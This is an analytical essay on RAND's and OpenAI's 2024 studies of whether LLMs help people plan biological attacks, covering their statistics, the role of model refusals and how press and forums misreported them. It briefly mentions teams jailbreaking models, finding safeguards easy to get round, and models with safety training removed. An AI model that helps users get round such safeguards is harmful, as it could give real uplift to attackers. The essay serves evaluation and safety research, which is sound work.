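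This reassurance applies only to the two models combined. For LLM A alone, the interval runs from about −1.8 to +2.0 points, so a large benefit can't be ruled out. The combined estimate also depends heavily on individual teams and scenarios. Leaving out the lowest-scoring LLM team would have shrunk the gap from 0.22 points to 0.03, while leaving out the fourth scenario would have widened it to 0.57. The fourth scenario's result is somewhat suspect because its internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and, in RAND's view, may have underperformed.

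RAND also did not say how many points would have been worrying. Mouton and colleagues define a meaningful advantage as useful information that is not otherwise readily accessible, but they do not convert this definition into a score. Vaccaro and colleagues, who cite the study as an example of an underpowered design, recommend following up a non-significant result with an equivalence test. If RAND had set a limit of 1 point in advance, it could have reported that the two models together probably added less than that.

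### Refusals and capability

Suppose the mechanic in the bicycle trial had refused to answer most questions about brakes and gears. The telephone group would have gone back to the manual, and its repairs would have been about as good as everyone else's. The workshop would have learned that the telephone service was useless, but very little about how much the mechanic knew.

LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams that used it told RAND it was not much help, especially on biology. One team said it "defaulted to using Google instead", and another found the model "really hard to jailbreak". Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why the LLM A teams and the internet-only teams had similar scores. In practice, much of the comparison was between teams that used the internet and teams that tried an LLM first and then used the internet.

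The result is still useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular product helps attackers when its guardrails are in place, but it depends on those guardrails continuing to work. A user with a better jailbreak, or a version of the model with its safety training removed, could get answers that RAND's teams did not. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without guardrails or models fine-tuned for a special purpose. They say such models might be less capable, though future versions may be both more proficient and less restricted.

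LLM B provides a better test of capability because it answered more readily, and one of its teams said the safeguards were easy to get round. The LLM B teams still had the lowest average, and Mouton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The model may have given them wrong information that they did not check, or they may have lost time checking it. Its useful answers also came in small pieces, and its guardrails still slowed the teams down. RAND did not have enough data to choose between these explanations. If an LLM gives so many wrong answers that checking them cancels out the benefit, it lacks an important capability. A change to the model, however, could remove the delays caused by guardrails.

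The separate scores for LLM A fit the idea that refusals hid some of its ability. Its teams did worse than the control arm in biology, where they complained most about refusals, and better in operations. But the pattern may have had nothing to do with what the model knew. Teams that could not make progress on the biology may have put more work into operations, as RAND believes the LLM A team in the third scenario did. None of these differences was significant, so the pattern is at most a reason to test the same model with and without guardrails.

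### No difference, no good plan and the "capability frontier"

The first of RAND's key findings is that attack planning currently lies beyond LLMs' "capability frontier as assistive tools". Mouton and colleagues then report no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without LLM assistance, and later add that no plan was satisfactory. They treat these three statements as parts of one result, although each needs different evidence.

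RAND's statement that it found no significant difference accurately describes the results. None of the nine comparisons in the table above has a p-value below 0.05, and the main comparison can be reproduced from the team scores.

No team wrote a satisfactory plan. The best of the fifteen scored 5.24, well short of the 7 at which RAND's "satisfactory" range begins. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, later used that 7 as a threshold of concern, proposing that AI would make this part of an attack much easier if a randomised trial found that people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree could use AI to write plans averaging 7. RAND's participants were different, but its eight LLM teams averaged 3.30. Even if LLMs had added 0.8 points to the control arm's average, the result would have been only 4.3.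 A small study can be quite reassuring about the average plan when scores are compared with an absolute standard like this.

An average may be the wrong thing to measure, since an attacker needs only one good plan. If 30% of LLM-assisted teams could write a satisfactory plan, there would still be a 6% chance that none of the eight main teams did so. The scores were low enough to make a 30% rate implausible, but a sample of eight teams is too small to rule out occasional successes.

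The low scores also do not measure uplift, because the teams with only internet access wrote poor plans too. Mouton and colleagues give three possible reasons for the lack of a difference. The participants may not have had the expertise to imitate real attackers, the design of the exercise may have prevented realistic plans, or a biological attack may be so difficult to plan that every plan has serious flaws. They concede that either of the first two could produce a null result even if LLMs were dangerous.

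They cite the historical record as evidence that biological attacks are difficult. Only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years (about 0.02%) used a biological weapon, and the median death toll was zero. But biological attacks may be rare because few people attempt them, and nearly all of that record comes from a time before chatbots. It is evidence about how dangerous the world was without LLMs, which is the baseline for an uplift study.

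The scores also do not show why the plans failed. Walsh suggested comparing the plans' content systematically, because two plans with the same low score may have quite different weaknesses. Mouton and colleagues similarly note that two plans might both get a 4.00 for biology on their scale for very different reasons. A single score might not reveal that an LLM could fix one kind of weakness but not the other.

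The claim about the capability frontier goes further than either of these facts. Mouton and colleagues take the idea of a frontier from a 2023 study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On tasks within the LLM's abilities, consultants who used it produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. On a task beyond its abilities, those with the LLM were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. If attack planning is beyond the frontier, LLMs should be unable to help with it even when they comply with requests.

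Some of the evidence suggests that the models did not help. LLM B answered fairly freely, yet its teams did not do better, and the researchers read all the chat logs and found no answer that gave a team a meaningful advantage. But four teams with LLM B are a small sample, and chat logs cannot measure uplift. The results from LLM A mostly show what happens when a model declines to answer. The two models together probably did not add a full point to the average plan's score, but a smaller benefit would still count as assistance.

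Mouton and colleagues write that they do not quantify how far attack planning lies beyond the frontier of LLMs' abilities, "only that it does". That claim may well have been right. The LLMs of 2023 made many mistakes, and planning an attack is a long task with many parts that have to fit together. But the study tested whether two models with guardrails improved the plans of particular teams, and a null result could have several causes besides the models' lack of ability. Mouton and colleagues could have written they saw no sign that attack planning lay within the frontier.

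### The key findings and the last page of the conclusions

Most of these limitations appear somewhere in RAND's report. Mouton and colleagues call their work an "initial empirical assessment", and Peppin and colleagues accordingly describe the findings as exploratory. The box of key findings on the first page includes the caveats that RAND did not measure how far LLMs were from being able to help, and that future tests should be more sensitive, with more researchers and more models.

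Mouton and colleagues do not say in the box how insensitive the existing test was. The figure of "approximately 1.0" and the remark that the lack of significance "may be a function of our small sample size" appear on page 16. They write in the final paragraph of the conclusions, on page 17, that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". In the next sentence they say that, within the limits of their method, they "did not identify any substantial advantage" for an attacker with an LLM over one with only the internet.

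This last wording fits the data much better than the first key finding, because it describes what the researchers looked for and failed to find, and leaves open whether a larger study would find something. Someone who reads only the first page is told that attack planning is beyond what LLMs can help with. RAND's online abstract goes further, stating that LLMs "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack", although the researchers had measured only the quality of written plans.

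The first key finding includes the qualifier "currently", and elsewhere Mouton and colleagues specify the models of summer 2023. They also warn that the finding might not last as models improve. In December 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. It does not contradict the 2023 experiment, because it concerns newer models.

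## OpenAI's study of GPT-4, January 2024: "at most a mild uplift"

OpenAI published its study six days after RAND's final report and avoided two of RAND's main problems. It tested 100 individuals instead of a dozen teams, and half of those with an LLM had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average than people with only the internet, but none of the differences passed OpenAI's strict significance test. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that one of them would have passed an ordinary test. It summarized the result by saying that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift". Both the test and the summary are open to dispute.

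### Two groups and two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to the control arm and 25 to the treatment arm. It analysed the groups separately, in effect running two experiments with 50 people each. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, and OpenAI warned against treating them as typical undergraduates.

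Gryphon Scientific, the firm that supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote five research tasks. Each covered one of the stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Everyone did all five tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. The tasks concerned different agents and processes, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable method. (Walsh describes the experiment as using just one threat scenario, which does not fit OpenAI's account.)

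An expert from Gryphon marked the answers against a detailed rubric without knowing which arm they came from. A second expert confirmed the marks, and OpenAI then checked them with an automatic grader. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant found it.

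Under the accuracy rubric, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task. This is realistic, since an attacker who fails at the first step cannot go on to the second. But as Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. The rule probably also widens the spread of scores, because a small gap in knowledge can lose a participant many points, and a wider spread makes any effect of the AI harder to detect.

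The experts in the treatment arm used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI considered this version too sensitive to give to the students, who used the standard version with guardrails. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When GPT-4 was used to classify the responses, it found refusals or technical errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. The guardrails hindered the students more often, but how much more depends on the counting method.

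Because of this decision, nobody can tell how much of the experts' larger gain from GPT-4 came from knowing more biology than the students and how much came from using a model that answered more freely. OpenAI removed this ambiguity in a later experiment, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), by randomly assigning both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o.

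Participants in the treatment arm didn't have to use the LLM. A few never did, and a few others relied on it entirely and visited no websites. OpenAI kept them all in the analysis, which is the right way to measure the effect of having access, but it noted that the results might understate what GPT-4 could do for someone who used it well. The more recent trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this concern is real, because LLMs alone often did better than novices using LLMs, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

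### The gains

These are the differences between the average scores of people with GPT-4 and people with only the internet, over all five tasks:

| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

Both students and experts were more accurate with GPT-4 on almost every task. On two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. Participants with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks any easier. Innovation scores were low with or without GPT-4, perhaps because participants had no reason to invent a new technique when a well-known one would work.

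OpenAI was cautious about the gain in completeness. LLMs write long, detailed answers, while people reading web pages may leave out details they found, even ones they considered important. The higher scores may therefore reflect how much people with GPT-4 wrote down rather than how much they knew.

An average can hide a few excellent answers, so OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. It treated 8 as a threshold for increased concern, although only a 10 meant that the answer would fully succeed. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but no difference was significant under Barnard's exact test, which is designed for proportions in small samples. OpenAI then compared the number of high scores per person in the two groups. For the experts this difference was not significant either, but OpenAI described the effect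 sizes as "moderately large". A threshold of 7 gave similar results, and very few people reached 9 on any task except ideation.

Counting high scores is closer to what matters for security than comparing averages, but it wastes information, because a 7 counts the same as a 1. If scores follow a bell curve and about one person in ten reaches the threshold, a pass-or-fail comparison needs roughly three times as many participants as a comparison of the scores themselves. (This calculation and those that follow are not OpenAI's unless attributed to it.)

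### Fifty tests and a footnote

OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests on all five measures, for all five tasks and in both groups, which makes 50 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, two or three of them would be significant by chance on average, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The appendix doesn't give the divisor. The corrected threshold would be 0.001 if OpenAI divided by 50, or 0.005 if it corrected each measure separately and divided by 10.

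None of the differences met the corrected threshold. OpenAI got the same result with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores and does not assume that they follow a bell curve.

In the footnote, OpenAI writes that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". It gives no p-value and does not specify whether it means the difference for experts, students or both. It most likely means the experts' gain of 0.88, since that is more than three times the students' gain.

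The total could be significant when no single task was, because averaging each person's five scores cancels out some of the luck in each one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that experts' scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people per arm, a gain of 0.88 points on a single task would have a one-sided p-value of 0.11. The five-task average has a smaller standard deviation, about 1.66 points, so the same gain would have a p-value of 0.03, which is significant by the ordinary standard but not by the corrected one.

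Walsh, describing the criticism of the study, writes that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". OpenAI conceded this only for total accuracy, in the footnote, which does not mention the separate tasks or the other four measures.

### What 25 people per arm could detect

OpenAI lists statistical power among the study's limitations and writes that the number of participants allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". Standard formulas for a one-sided t-test with 25 people per arm show how large an effect would have to be. The first two columns below assume only that scores follow a bell curve. The last two also use the invented standard deviation of 2.5 points.

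| Significance threshold | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | The same in points | Power to detect a true gain of 0.88 points on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no correction) | 0.7 | 1.8 | 34% |
| 0.005 (10 tests) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.001 (50 tests) | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3% |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. After the correction, OpenAI's tests could reliably detect only effects much larger than that. If GPT-4 really added 0.88 points on every task, the corrected tests would miss the gain on any given task more than nine times out of ten.

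The comparison of high scores could also reliably detect only a large difference. If 4% of people reach a score of 8 with only the internet, around 30% would have to reach it with GPT-4 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even without a correction.

A larger study would be the remedy, but OpenAI had two reasons to keep this one small. Every participant learns something about how to create a biological threat, and OpenAI wanted to be able to repeat the study with new people, as other companies might also do. The other reason was cost, since Walsh reports that experts received $100 an hour, and OpenAI also had to pay for software and security. With the same invented figures, a study would need about 250 experts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.88-point gain on a single task at the 0.001 threshold. About 45 per arm would be enough for a single uncorrected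 test of each expert's average over the five tasks.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, argued in his newsletter that the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He mainly objected to its use of the Bonferroni correction, which he said statisticians use to guard against researchers who have no clear hypothesis, try many comparisons and report the one that happened to work. OpenAI, he argued, had an obvious hypothesis, that an LLM makes people more accurate. Testing it takes one comparison of total accuracy, and according to OpenAI's footnote that comparison was significant. Marcus thought OpenAI had done the reverse of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests to make a weak result look strong. In his view it had, probably by accident, underreported a result that it should have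 treated as significant.

Marcus was right about the main question, which is whether GPT-4 helps at all. OpenAI answered it with a method suited to narrower questions, such as whether GPT-4 helps with formulation in particular. Testing 50 such combinations requires some protection against lucky results. A test of whether GPT-4 helps at all should compare one overall score per person, which needs no correction for the number of tasks behind it.

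But it's easier to pick out the obvious test after seeing the results. OpenAI named five measures and did not call any of them primary. A researcher planning the analysis in advance might have chosen accuracy or completeness, and either the experts or the students, so there were at least four reasonable tests. Correcting for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and OpenAI's footnote does not show whether the difference would have met it. In Marcus's favour, OpenAI lists accuracy first and uses it in its one-sentence summary. The experts also had the version of GPT-4 without refusals, which makes them the natural group for testing what the model could do.

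Marcus quotes an academic friend who expected a more elaborate analysis to show a "massively significant" effect, because nine of the ten accuracy comparisons (five tasks in two groups) favoured GPT-4. OpenAI's footnote suggests a weaker result, since a tiny p-value for total accuracy would have survived the correction.

His other statistical arguments are less convincing. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting tails every time, which has a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the five results were not independent like coin flips, because the same 50 experts did all the tasks. If the treatment arm happened to get a few more of the best biologists, it would tend to come out ahead on every task even if GPT-4 didn't help.

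This problem grows with the correlation between people's results on different tasks. If GPT-4 had no effect and the correlation were 0.3, the treatment arm would have the higher average on all five tasks about one time in ten. At a correlation of 0.5, this would happen one time in six. Comparing total scores avoids the problem because each person contributes only one number.

Marcus also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. He said one interpretation was that experts were four times more likely to succeed with an LLM, and he found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned this.

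With so few successes, the ratio is almost meaningless. Five of the 50 experts reached the threshold. If GPT-4 had made no difference, the chance that at least four of those five would land in the treatment arm can be counted exactly:

(12,650 × 25 + 53,130) / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17

The denominator is the number of ways to choose five people from 50. The numerator is the number of those choices with four or five people from the treatment arm. Luck alone would produce a gap this large in favour of GPT-4 about one time in six. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. If one more expert in the control arm had scored an 8, the ratio would have been 2. Marcus had also picked this task out of ten comparisons after seeing the results, a practice the Bonferroni correction guards against.

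He was also too quick to conclude, from how few students reached the threshold, that non-experts are not much of a worry. The students were using a model with guardrails, so their scores may reflect those guardrails more than what GPT-4 could do for a beginner. The 0.63-point difference between the two groups' gains could also easily be luck. If both groups' scores vary as in the invented example, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.7 to +1.9.

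OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to Marcus publicly. In the *GPT-4o System Card*, published later that year, it classified GPT-4o as low risk for biological threats. The card charts the pass rates from OpenAI's follow-up experiment, but the accompanying text gives no p-values or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from it how precise the comparison was.

### What one planned test would have settled

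Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and "a single preregistered test", one that researchers commit to publicly before collecting data. If OpenAI had preregistered the experts' total accuracy as the single test in its first study, there would have been no dispute about the correction. The headline would have been that experts with an unrestricted GPT-4 were significantly more accurate than experts with only the internet. Hong and colleagues later took this approach in their laboratory trial, choosing a primary outcome and calculating the sample size they needed for it.

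A planned test would not have shown whether a gain of 0.88 points is dangerous. Its result would have applied to people who already had PhDs in biology, using a version of GPT-4 that the public could not use. It might also have missed a real effect. With the invented figures, a single test of the experts' average accuracy has a power of only about 58%, so if GPT-4 really did add 0.88 points, about two in five such studies would find nothing significant.

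OpenAI could have reported the separate tasks alongside the main test and labelled them exploratory. Readers would then have known that the conclusion was based on the test of total accuracy, and that the other results were suggestions for further research. OpenAI came close to the side-by-side reporting that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, but it put the corrected result in the body of the report and the uncorrected one in a footnote.

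### "At most", "mild" and "conclusive"

In the summary at the top of its report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". It added in the next sentence that the uplift is "not large enough to be conclusive".

"At most" suggests an upper limit. The gain of 0.88 points is an estimate of the average effect, and the true effect could as easily be above it as below it. An upper limit has to come from a confidence interval, and OpenAI's summary has none. The footnote allows a rough calculation, provided that it refers to the experts' gain and to the same kind of one-sided test that OpenAI used elsewhere. For such a test to be significant with 25 people per arm, the difference has to be at least 1.68 times its standard error. The standard error was therefore no more than 0.88/1.68, or 0.52 points. A 95% interval extends 2.01 standard errors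 on either side of the estimate, so its upper end is no higher than

0.88 + 2.01 × 0.52 ≈ 1.9 points.

The upper limit also cannot be much lower than this, because the difference was not significant after the correction. Even if OpenAI corrected for all 50 tests, that result implies an upper limit of at least 1.4 points. The upper limit for the experts' average gain in accuracy is therefore between 1.4 and 1.9 points, roughly twice the figure that OpenAI called mild.

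Whether 1.9 points is still mild depends on the threshold of concern, and OpenAI wrote that it did not know what threshold to use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later proposed that an AI model poses an intolerable risk if it raises the accuracy or completeness of attack plans by 25 percentage points. On a scale from 1 to 10, which spans nine points, that is 2.25 points. The experts' average gain was well below this, and the top of the interval, 1.9 points, was also below it. The data do support an upper bound, though OpenAI did not calculate one and the threshold was proposed more than a year later.

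The bound holds only for the average over five tasks. The same proposal applies its threshold to each stage of an attack separately, and the study is much less informative about single stages. In the invented example, a gain of 0.88 points on one task has an interval from −0.5 to +2.3, which just crosses the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* also sets a limit of 25 percentage points for the increase in an attacker's chance of success. In the formulation task, the share of experts with high scores rose by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +31. The comparison is rough, because a high score on a written task is not a successful attack, but on this measure the study could not rule out a worrying effect at a single stage.

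*OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post about the study, argued that the study was too small to detect small effects but still showed that models do not have a strong one. This is fair for the experts' average accuracy, since an effect much above 1.9 points would fit the data badly. But the post applies the conclusion to people's "ability to create bioweapons", while OpenAI tested only whether participants could find and write down information.

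A more charitable reading of "at most" is "a mild uplift or none", which fits the data better. The phrase might also reflect that the experts had a GPT-4 without refusals, since the public version would presumably help them less. But OpenAI's participants worked alone for a few hours, and their GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code, so a group with several weeks and better tools might gain more.

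Whether the gain seems mild depends on the unit. A gain of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale looks small. Given the limits on the standard error worked out above, the same gain was probably between 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. Marcus wrote of the 0.88 points, "That's a lot." OpenAI called the gains in accuracy "mild" in the summary and the effect on experts' high scores "moderately large" in the appendix.

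The phrase "not large enough to be conclusive" mentions only the size of the effect, but the result also depended on the sample size. With 100 experts in each arm and the invented spread of scores, the same gain of 0.88 points would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.0001, which would pass even the threshold for 50 tests. A reader could easily take OpenAI's wording to mean that the effect was too small to worry about, rather than that the study had too few participants to be conclusive.

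OpenAI's discussion section describes the findings better. The company writes that, although none of the results were significant, it interprets them to indicate that access to the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". This sentence specifies the model, the people and the outcome, and "may" expresses about as much confidence as the evidence supports. It would have made a good summary if it had also said that experts with access scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale, and that the data are compatible with anything from almost no gain to nearly 2 points.

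Any limit also applies only to the model OpenAI tested, a GPT-4 from June 2023. OpenAI kept using long-form questions about biological threats that it had built with Gryphon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) now lists these questions as saturated, meaning that newer models score too high for the questions to distinguish between them.

### Why the result differed from RAND's

OpenAI noticed that its conclusion was less reassuring than RAND's and suggested several reasons. Its study had a larger sample, and its experts used a model that did not refuse requests. The scoring rubric and tasks were also different, and individuals completed OpenAI's tasks in hours, while RAND's teams had weeks.

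The model without refusals is the most plausible of these reasons. Refusals had held back RAND's teams, and in OpenAI's own study the students, who had the guardrails, gained less than the experts. But the students also had different training from the experts, and about half of them used LLMs every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no sign, however, that experience with LLMs affected accuracy.

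OpenAI's larger sample could explain why it came closer to a significant result, since a bigger study gives a more precise estimate. But a bigger sample does not raise the estimate, so it could not explain why OpenAI's participants did better with an LLM while RAND's did slightly worse.

The difference in tasks may matter more. OpenAI asked specific questions with correct answers, which suits an LLM well. RAND's teams had to choose an approach and fit its parts together. They also had seven weeks, which was plenty of time to find for themselves whatever an LLM could have told them. An LLM could easily improve people's answers to OpenAI's questions without improving the work of RAND's teams.

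OpenAI said RAND had concluded that LLMs "do not increase information access at this time". RAND had scored the viability of finished plans and did not measure access to information, so the two studies could both be right. Their results may not differ by much, since RAND's interval included gains of up to 0.8 points on its 9-point scale and OpenAI's interval for experts started close to zero. The scales measure different things, but the results do not contradict each other on whether LLMs help.

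### Missed dangers and false alarms

OpenAI's report contains a strong argument against its own statistical method. OpenAI notes that much of modern statistics aims to prevent false positives, in which researchers announce an effect that isn't there. This makes sense in most of science, because a false discovery wastes other people's time. But OpenAI wanted its study to work as a "tripwire", an early warning that a model might be dangerous and needs more testing. For that purpose, a false negative could be much worse than a false positive, since a missed danger may lead a company to release a harmful model, while a false alarm leads only to another round of tests.

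The Bonferroni correction does the opposite of what this argument supports. OpenAI acknowledged this in the appendix, where it reported the corrected tests and stressed that such methods were designed to minimise false positives. It offered no alternative and asked other researchers for help in choosing better methods.

One alternative is a more lenient significance threshold. Suppose a study ran a single test of the experts' average accuracy, again with the invented figures and a true gain of 0.88 points. The tripwire would go off 58% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 and about 85% of the time at 0.20. At 0.20, it would also go off in one study out of five if GPT-4 gave no help. A company might accept that rate if each alarm only meant running a larger study, but it might not if each alarm meant delaying a product. A lenient threshold also works only with very few tests, since 50 tests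 at 0.20 would produce about ten false alarms for a harmless model.

OpenAI's result should probably have counted as an alarm by the standard of a tripwire, which is meant to warn of danger before there is proof. The experts' gain in total accuracy was significant by the ordinary standard, more of them reached high scores on every task, and the model they used had no guardrails that could mask its abilities. These findings don't prove that GPT-4 was dangerous. OpenAI did treat them as a reason for more research, writing that the results indicated "a clear and urgent need for more work in this domain".

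## How the two studies were retold in press releases, headlines, forums and reviews

Far more people probably read an abstract, a headline or a forum title about the two January 2024 studies than read the reports. The most important change in how the results were described came in RAND's and OpenAI's own summaries, which turned findings about plans and written answers into claims about risk and misuse. Journalists also made some mistakes when they summarized the results.

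### How plans became risk

RAND's experts scored written plans. Discussing the scores, Mouton and colleagues wrote that using the LLMs they studied "does not appear to significantly increase the risks of a biological weapon attack". This sentence is already about attacks, which the experiment did not test, but it is hedged. It covers only the LLMs in the study, "appear" marks it as an inference, and "significantly" allows for a small increase.

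RAND's summaries repeated the claim about attacks but gradually dropped the hedges. The abstract in library catalogues, credited to Mouton and colleagues, ends by stating that existing LLMs "did not measurably change the operational risk of such an attack". A shorter abstract from RAND ends the same way but omits "operational", the last remaining hint that the study was about planning.

A statistician might read "measurably" as an admission that the study could not measure a change, which is fair for a comparison of twelve teams. Most other readers will probably think that RAND had a reliable way to measure a change and found none worth mentioning.

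RAND also issued a press release, which DailyAI reports was titled *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack*. "Meaningfully" implies that RAND had decided how large an increase would matter, but RAND had not set a number. The title also extends the result from two chatbots to all artificial intelligence, including specialised tools for designing proteins. Walsh quotes the report and press release as concluding, without any such qualifier, that LLMs "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

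RAND's 25 January newsletter made the strongest claim, that existing LLMs can generate troubling content but "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". This is stronger than the first key finding, that attack planning lies beyond the LLMs' capability frontier. The newsletter item omits the number of teams, the p-value, the refusals and the date of the models.

The table shows how the wording changed. It describes only the quoted statements, so a document may contain other caveats elsewhere.

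| Text | Claim | Uncertainty | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, results | Scores 0.22 points lower with an LLM | p-value of 0.64, twelve teams | Two LLMs of summer 2023 | Plans |
| Report, discussion | "does not appear to significantly increase the risks" | "appear", "significantly" | "the LLMs that we studied" | Attacks |
| Long abstract | "did not measurably change the operational risk" | "measurably" | "existing generation" | Attacks |
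| Short abstract | "did not measurably change the risk" | "measurably" | "existing generation" | Attacks |
| Press release, title | "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk" | "Meaningfully" | "Current Artificial Intelligence" | Attacks |
| Press release, as Walsh quotes it | "do not increase the risk" | None | LLMs, undated | Attacks |
| Newsletter | "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan" | None | "existing LLMs" | Planning and facilitating attacks |

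The retellings did keep one kind of hedge, the warning that future models might be more dangerous. The newsletter ends with it, and DailyAI quotes Mouton as saying that the inability of today's LLMs to close the knowledge gap "doesn't preclude the possibility that they may be able to in the future". The warning is sensible, but it implies that today's LLMs are known to be unable to close the gap and that only later models are in doubt. Readers also needed to know that the study could have missed a benefit from the models it tested.

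Words like "existing", "current" and "today's" also go out of date. The models were from the summer of 2023, already about half a year old when the report appeared, and the sentences are still online without that date. The title of a later RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey states that contemporary models increase biological weapons risk. Someone who now finds that paper next to RAND's press release could easily think RAND had changed its mind about the same systems.

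### "Finds no effect"

On the day RAND published its report, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, posted the key findings. The post is now called *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* (2024). Its original title was "RAND doesn't believe current LLMs are helpful for bioweapons development". Someone who helps run the forum changed it, arguing that an organisation as big as RAND does not have beliefs that specific.

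The new title improved on the old one by using "viability", which is close to what the experts scored. But it applied the word to attacks instead of plans, and "finds no effect" is the standard misreading of a null result. People on the forum were much more careful about who had reached the conclusion than about whether the data supported it.

The next day, Lizka (2024) reused the title for a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members have long worried about engineered pandemics. The text was much more careful than the title. Lizka explained that eight teams had an LLM and four did not, quoted RAND's statement that the scores were "statistically indistinguishable", and pointed out that nobody had tested how well the teams would carry out their plans.

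Readers of both posts noticed limitations that RAND's newsletter had left out. One wrote that the results apply only to LLMs with guardrails, and so provide little evidence about models whose users can remove the safety training. Another asked whether a test on RAND researchers applies to real terrorists, who are often incompetent. But a third, who wanted a title that mentioned planning, still called the study considerable evidence that current LLMs were not much help with any part of developing a bioweapon, even though RAND's teams had done no laboratory work.

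DailyAI accurately quotes RAND's finding of "no statistically significant difference" in the viability of the plans, but then misstates it: "In other words, ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google." RAND scored the quality of plans, and a plan can be poor even if the people who wrote it learned a lot from a chatbot. DailyAI had also told readers a paragraph earlier that RAND hadn't said ChatGPT was one of its models.

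### One sentence from OpenAI, many headlines

OpenAI's summary, that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", was harder to repeat because "uplift" is jargon and "biological threat creation accuracy" is an unfamiliar term for the accuracy of written answers to research questions. Silicon Republic (2024), an Irish technology news site, garbled it as a mild increase in "the ability to create accurate biological threats".

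OpenAI summarized the study in a post on X, which Silicon Republic reproduced, saying that current models are "at most, mildly useful for this kind of misuse". The study had tested only one model, GPT-4, and had measured the accuracy of written answers, but the post made a claim about "current models" and their usefulness for misuse. The post also omitted the statement that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive.

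Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* quotes the researchers as concluding that GPT-4 gives at most a mild uplift "in information acquisition for biological threat creation". This phrase is not on OpenAI's web page now and may never have been, so Bloomberg may have worked from an advance copy. It is the better wording because "information acquisition" is what the study tested, and a journalist would have found it harder to turn into a claim about the ability to make a weapon.

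Bloomberg's headline and opening sentence reported an uplift as a risk. The opening sentence said that GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk. But risk also depends on how many people want to attack, what else they lack, and how bad an attack would be, so a small uplift can come with a large risk. Marcus argued that in this field even a tiny effect could be disastrous.

Other headlines gave a probability instead of the size of the uplift. The Verge published *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, and Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) begins with a similar "slight chance". OpenAI had estimated how much GPT-4 helps on average, which it called mild, not how likely it is to help. The headlines make help sound unlikely, but the data suggest that GPT-4 probably did help the experts at least a little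 with their answers.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* incorrectly converted the experts' gain of 0.88 points into "an 8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon". An 8.8% increase would normally mean a score 8.8% above the control arm's average. If that average had been 5, for example, a gain of 0.88 points would have been an increase of nearly 18%. The gain is about 10% of the scale's nine-point range, which runs from 1 to 10. Gizmodo also described the task as planning a weapon from start to finish, although OpenAI had deliberately made the five tasks unrelated.

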